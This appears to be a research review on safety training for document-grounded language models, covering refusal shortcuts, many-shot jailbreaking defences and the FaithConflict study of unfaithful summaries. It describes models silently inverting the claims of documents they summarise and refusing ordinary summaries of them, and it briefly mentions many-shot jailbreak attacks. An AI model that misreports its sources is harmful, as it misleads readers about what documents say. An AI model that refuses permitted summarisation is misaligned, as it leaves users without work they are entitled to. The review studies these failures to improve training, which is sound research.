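| Instruction | None | Answer the question from the document below |
| Document | None | An encyclopedia passage on the history of car alarms |
| Question | How can I get into my neighbor's car without setting off the alarm? | The same |
| Training answer | I can't help you get into someone else's car. If you are locked out of your own, a locksmith can help. | The same |

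Short safety examples give the model no practice at refusing when a document comes with the question. An and colleagues suspect that this lack of practice weakens refusals.

Adding only short safety examples could even teach the template shortcut. Suppose a developer mixes 1,000 harmless document questions with 1,000 harmful requests that have no documents. Every prompt with a document then gets an answer, and every prompt without one gets a refusal. The model can fit this data by checking for a document and ignoring whether the request is harmful. If the developer adds documents to 100 of the harmful requests, 100 of the 1,100 document prompts (about 9%) require a refusal, and the shortcut no longer fits the data. Format-matched safety data applies the same idea to short tasks.

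Safety examples that include documents could teach the model a different shortcut. If every document about weapons is paired with a refusal, the model may learn to refuse any question about such a document, including a historian's. Pairing the same documents with harmless questions as well should prevent this. Nobody appears to have tested either shortcut directly on document data, but Huang and colleagues' results are consistent with the first shortcut.

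### Later research and developers' reports

No later study appears to have repeated Huang and colleagues' comparison. The closest parallel is *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, which used short prompts and measured bad advice rather than failed refusals. After training on 1,000 examples that encouraged people to keep or share research data, four models more often gave advice that would violate app users' privacy. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help, but adding 50 examples of good advice about user privacy returned the rate to about its original level. Safety data may therefore need to cover the situation in which the model fails. For grounded answering, one known situation is a harmful request with documents in the prompt.

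*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes safety training for long prompts that uses examples of safe behavior after a series of unsafe conversations. This training largely stopped attacks that used up to 256 such conversations, with little or no increase in refusals of harmless requests. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) also reduced these attacks by combining fine-tuning with changes to the input.

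Meta also tested its largest Llama 3 model on questions about long documents containing information that people could misuse. The model was safer than two competitors, but it refused more harmless requests than one of them. Meta did not describe any safety training examples that included ordinary documents. The low scores that Lu and colleagues measured for the smaller Llama 3.1 models suggest that safety training on unsafe conversations does not fully protect a model when the prompt contains an ordinary document. Meta found that an 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than a 70-billion-parameter one, so a mix that works for a large model may not contain enough safety data for a small one.

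In *Command A* (2025), Cohere, which sells models for retrieval over company documents, instead trained separate models for different abilities, including safety, and averaged their weights. To keep the models compatible, it added a small amount of data from other areas to each one's training. Its safety data includes reworded harmful requests and harmless requests with similar wording, but Cohere's description of that data does not mention documents in the prompt. *From 128K to 4M* (2025), which presents a method for extending a model's context to 4 million tokens, does not address safety training at all.

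*Don't Walk the Line* (2025) includes a small test of how document questions affect safety training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning with a reward from a safety classifier, then repeated the training with 1,970 added prompts from HotpotQA, each up to 1,000 words long. The final harm score was 0.05 with the added prompts and 0.03 without them, compared with 0.16 for the original model. The document questions may have slightly reduced the safety gain, but most of it remained.

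Most long-text tasks in these studies are broader than answering questions from retrieved text. In Lu and colleagues' test, the average safety rate with long texts was 46.3% for question answering but below 30% for summarizing, rewriting, brainstorming and writing new content. The overall scores may therefore understate the safety of a system that only answers questions, but many retrieval systems also write summaries and drafts.

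## Removing safety data from Tulu 3: what safety training costs in faithfulness

Safety data can protect a model's refusals, but it could also make the model less faithful to documents that contain dangerous or offensive claims. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues tested this by training the same model with and without safety data. The version trained with safety data was somewhat less faithful on sensitive topics than the version trained without it, and about as faithful on others. Most of the unfaithfulness was still present in the version trained without safety data.

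### Paired documents

The researchers built FaithConflict, a test set of 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair use the same text, which averages 264 words and presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. Only the claim differs. The confirming document makes a claim that models generally accept, such as that infants should sleep on their backs, while the opposing document makes a conflicting claim, such as that they should sleep on their stomachs.

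Safety topics (health misinformation, scientific misinformation and social bias) account for 386 of the pairs, and plain facts and mathematics account for 248. The other 306 concern contested political, moral and scientific questions, which serve as a control because a model should have no firm belief about them.

Each model had to summarize each document in one sentence, and a judge model compared the summary with the document. On 100 summaries that five people also labeled, the judge always agreed with the majority about whether the summary was faithful. The main measure is the FaithGap:

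$$\text{FaithGap} = \text{FaithRate}_{\text{confirming}} - \text{FaithRate}_{\text{opposing}}$$

For example, after DPO, the released 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model faithfully summarized 96.2% of confirming documents and 70.1% of opposing ones, so its FaithGap is $96.2 - 70.1 = 26.1$ points. A gap of zero would mean that the model reports claims equally faithfully whether or not it accepts them. Poor reading comprehension cannot easily explain a large gap, because the two documents are otherwise identical.

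All 22 models had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 points. On the contested questions, every model's gap was within 5 points of zero.

### Silent inversion, refusal and disclaimers

A model can be unfaithful in several ways, some much more misleading than others. The examples below are invented responses to a document that says infants sleep most safely on their stomachs.

| Response | Invented example | Counts as faithful |
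|---|---|---|
| Plain report | The study found that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs. | Yes |
| Report with a disclaimer | The same sentence, then "Note: this contradicts medical advice." | Yes |
| Hedging | The study claims that infants may sleep more safely on their stomachs. | No |
| Refusal | I can't summarize this document. | No |
| Silent inversion | The study found that infants sleep most safely on their backs. | No |

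A reader who gets a refusal knows that the summary is missing, but a silently inverted summary leads the reader to believe that the document says the opposite of what it does. A judge that looks only for harmful content would rate the inverted summary as safe, so this failure would not show up in attack success rates.

Silent inversion became much more common after DPO. On opposing documents about safety topics, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model inverted 6.2% of claims after SFT and 46.9% after DPO. Hedging rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

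A large FaithGap can partly reflect open refusals, because refusals count as unfaithful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, 32.3 points, but it openly refused to summarize 19.4% of opposing documents. If those refusals counted as acceptable, its gap would be about 13 points. The same correction would not reduce the gaps of the released Tulu 3 models, which never refused an opposing document when asked for a plain summary.

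### Training with and without safety data

To measure the effect of safety data, Zahraei and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B, a pretrained model with no chat or safety training. They trained it twice using the SFT and DPO stages of Tulu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI for turning a pretrained model into a chat model. One run used the full data, and the other left out the safety data.

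For the second version, the researchers used another language model, Qwen3-32B, to screen every training conversation for refusals, warnings, moral or legal objections, and attempts to steer the user toward something safer. They kept only the conversations it confidently labeled free of these, then repeated randomly chosen ones until the dataset was back to its original size, so they could leave the other training settings unchanged.

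They measured safety with an alignment score, the average of several tests from the suite that *Olmo 3* (2025) describes. The suite includes HarmBench and tests of disguised harmful requests. It also includes XSTest, which tests for over-refusal, so the alignment score is not purely a refusal rate. The capability score averages general skills.

| Training data | Alignment score | Capability score | FaithGap, safety topics | FaithGap, facts and math | FaithGap, contested questions | FaithGap, all |
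|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, full data | 88.2 | 67.4 | 17.1 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 9.7 |
| SFT, no safety data | 49.6 | 59.5 | 14.9 | 10.3 | −0.5 | 8.7 |
| DPO, full data | 80.1 | 64.3 | 40.4 | 20.8 | −0.9 | 21.8 |
| DPO, no safety data | 48.4 | 59.1 | 32.9 | 25.0 | 0.2 | 20.2 |

Removing the safety data cut the alignment score by 38.6 points after SFT and 31.7 after DPO. It also shrank the gap on safety topics by 2.2 and 7.5 points, respectively. For most developers, the smaller gap would not be worth the lower alignment score, especially since the capability score also fell.

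The overall gap barely moved, partly because the effects differed by topic. After DPO, the gap shrank by 7.5 points on safety topics but grew by 4.2 on facts and mathematics and by 1.1 on contested questions. Weighting each change by the group's share of the documents gives

$$0.41 \times (-7.5) + 0.26 \times 4.2 + 0.33 \times 1.1 \approx -1.6 \text{ points}$$

which matches the fall from 21.8 to 20.2. The opposing changes cancel about half of the improvement on safety topics. But even without them, the overall gap would have fallen by only about 3 points, because safety topics make up 41% of the documents.

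Zahraei and colleagues suggest that weaker alignment training makes a model rely more on its own knowledge, which would explain why it became less faithful on facts and mathematics. The evidence for this is thin, because chance alone could produce a difference of almost 8 points with 248 documents if the two models' results were independent. On safety topics, chance could produce a difference of about 7 points, so the 7.5-point improvement only just exceeds that margin and the 2.2-point improvement after SFT falls within it. Testing both models on the same documents should narrow these margins somewhat, but the margins do not include variation between training runs.

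The fall in capability may also come from the filter rather than the loss of safety data. The filter dropped any conversation whose classification was uncertain, and the repeated examples made the data less varied. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports a narrower experiment that left out only the dedicated safety datasets during SFT. The safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while the average of the eleven other tests fell by only about half a point. One of those tests, DROP, consists of questions about supplied passages, and the model scored 61.3 with the safety data and 59.4 without it. Safety data therefore did not seem to harm ordinary reading comprehension, though DROP has no passages designed to contradict what a model has learned.

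### Where the rest of the gap comes from

Zahraei and colleagues' figures suggest that safety supervision contributes less to unfaithfulness on safety topics than they claim in calling it a primary driver. Removing the safety data reduced the gap after DPO from 40.4 to 32.9 points, or by less than a fifth. DPO also added almost as much to the overall gap without safety data (11.5 points) as with it (12.1 points).

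With the full data, DPO lowered the alignment score from 88.2 to 80.1 but more than doubled the FaithGap, so the gap did not simply rise with the alignment score.

The researchers propose that the preference pairs are responsible because a faithful summary of an objectionable claim is rejected as not "harmless and helpful." But according to *Tulu 3*, GPT-4o rated the candidate answers for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness, with no separate rating for harmlessness. A judge rating truthfulness might mark down a summary that repeats a false claim, even when the task is only to report what a document says. That would also explain why most of the gap remained after the safety data was removed. This explanation is an inference, since neither study removed the truthfulness rating and retrained the model.

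A test of the Tulu 3 reward model gives it some support. A reward model is trained on preference data to predict which of two answers people or judges would prefer. Zahraei and colleagues gave it pairs of faithful and unfaithful responses written from fixed templates, so that the responses differed mainly in how they treated the claim. The model scored the faithful response higher in 97.4% of pairs on contested questions and 78.6% on safety topics, but in only 23.1% on plain factual errors, such as the Sun orbiting the Earth. Those errors pose no safety risk, so a general tendency to reward true statements explains the low figure better than a tendency to reward harmless ones.

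The test is less conclusive for safety topics. When the researchers used real model outputs instead of templates, the reward model slightly preferred unfaithful responses on those topics, but the difference was not statistically significant. Corrections may have scored well because they were fluent.

### From summaries to questions

The main experiment used summaries, but the researchers also asked the released models what each study concluded about a given topic, instructing them to rely only on the document. This task is closer to retrieval-grounded answering, and the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 models show a different pattern on it.

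| Released Tulu 3 model, 8 billion parameters | FaithGap, summaries | FaithGap, questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT without safety data | 3.8 | 24.4 |
| SFT | 6.3 | 26.3 |
| DPO | 26.1 | 23.2 |

With questions, the gap was already large after SFT, even in the version without safety data, and DPO did not widen it. Safety data made a difference of about 2 points in either format. In the larger Tulu 3 model, however, the gap on questions rose from 13.0 points after SFT to 35.1 after DPO. Developers therefore cannot assume that results from summaries apply to question answering, or that results from an 8-billion-parameter model apply to a larger one.

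Across the 19 open models, the gap on questions averaged 30.6 points for safety topics, 9.5 for facts and mathematics, and 0.5 for contested questions. The extra loss of faithfulness on safety topics therefore occurs on questions as well as summaries.

### Instructions that ask for faithfulness

The simplest fix is to tell the model to be faithful to the document. Zahraei and colleagues tested fifteen models with an instruction to report only what the document states, without adding knowledge, opinion or judgment.

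The instruction helped most of the models. The median improvement in faithfulness on opposing documents was 8.8 points, and GPT-4o improved from 78.6% to 96.1%. The paper counts five models as getting worse, but one of these, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, stayed at 94.3%, and another fell by only 0.3 points. The clear losses were in Gemma-3-12B (6.6 points) and the final 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model (5.2 points).

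The instruction backfired with Gemma-3-12B. Without it, the model often reported the claim in a document about social bias and then added a separate disclaimer, which counts as faithful. The instruction ruled out disclaimers, and faithfulness on those documents fell from 86.9% to 60.6%. A developer who wants both faithfulness and caution could instead ask for an accurate report followed by a clearly separate note, though the researchers did not test such a prompt.

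An instruction in the prompt does not change the model's weights, so it cannot weaken refusals when the prompt omits it. It could still change how the model responds to harmful requests when it is included, but the study did not measure this.

### Rebuilt preference pairs

For a second repair, the researchers reran only the DPO stage of training, starting from the released 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 SFT model. They used 1,119 new pairs in which the chosen answer was a faithful summary of an opposing document and the rejected answer was an unfaithful one. The method resembles Context-DPO but uses summaries instead of questions.

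The FaithGap was 10.7 points, about half the released DPO model's 21.6. A comparison with the model before DPO better shows whether this is a repair. All results below use the same prompt and no system prompt.

| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | Faithful, confirming | Faithful, opposing | FaithGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT (starting point) | 94.7% | 88.4% | 6.3 |
| After the original DPO | 95.7% | 74.1% | 21.6 |
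| After the rebuilt DPO | 97.4% | 86.7% | 10.7 |

DPO on the rebuilt pairs did not make the model more faithful to opposing documents. On safety topics, for instance, it was faithful to 86.0% of them before DPO and 85.0% afterward. Much of the apparent gain may come from leaving out the original preference data, which contained 271,409 pairs. Training on both sets together would show whether the new pairs can counteract the effect of the original ones.

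Zahraei and colleagues did not measure refusals or general ability after this training, so the result cannot show whether a model can keep both its faithfulness and its refusals. The omission is unfortunate because the starting model had already undergone safety training, and the new pairs taught it to report false and biased claims. Refusal tests before and after the training would have filled the four-cell table for this kind of grounding fine-tuning.

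The researchers also changed a model's internal activations without retraining it. In Gemma-3-27B, they found a direction that separated opposing documents from confirming ones. Pushing the activations along a related direction raised the model's faithfulness on 100 documents from 76% to 93%. One end corresponds to words like "according" and the other to words like "despite," so the directions seem to reflect whether the model attributes a claim to a source or distances itself from it. It is unknown whether the same change would affect refusals of harmful requests.

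### False claims and harmful requests

FaithConflict's documents state false or biased claims in the style of a credible scientific announcement. Few documents in a company's files make such claims or use that style, so the gaps can't be used to estimate how often a deployed system will misreport its sources. The study also tested seven models on 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation. The models gave unfaithful summaries of 37% to 46% of the posts, but silent inversion almost disappeared, with 2 cases in 4,592 responses. Hedging was the most common failure under the plain prompt. The posts have no confirming versions, so these rates may include ordinary errors unrelated to the models' beliefs.

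Reporting a false claim also differs from helping with a harmful request. A model can accurately report a document's claim that a vaccine is dangerous and still refuse to explain how to make a poison. The experiment shows that safety data can reduce faithful reporting on sensitive topics, but not that faithful reporting requires weaker refusals. It also involved removing safety data from a broad chat-training mix, whereas a developer doing grounding fine-tuning would add safety examples to a narrower set of document questions. The loss of faithfulness could be larger or smaller in that setting, depending partly on whether the safety examples teach the model to reject sensitive documents or only harmful uses of them.

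The study also does not separate the effect of DPO from the effect of its preference data. Training on the same preference pairs with another algorithm might widen the gap just as much, and DPO on pairs that reward accurate reporting might not widen it at all. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to train copies of one model on the same preference data with different algorithms.
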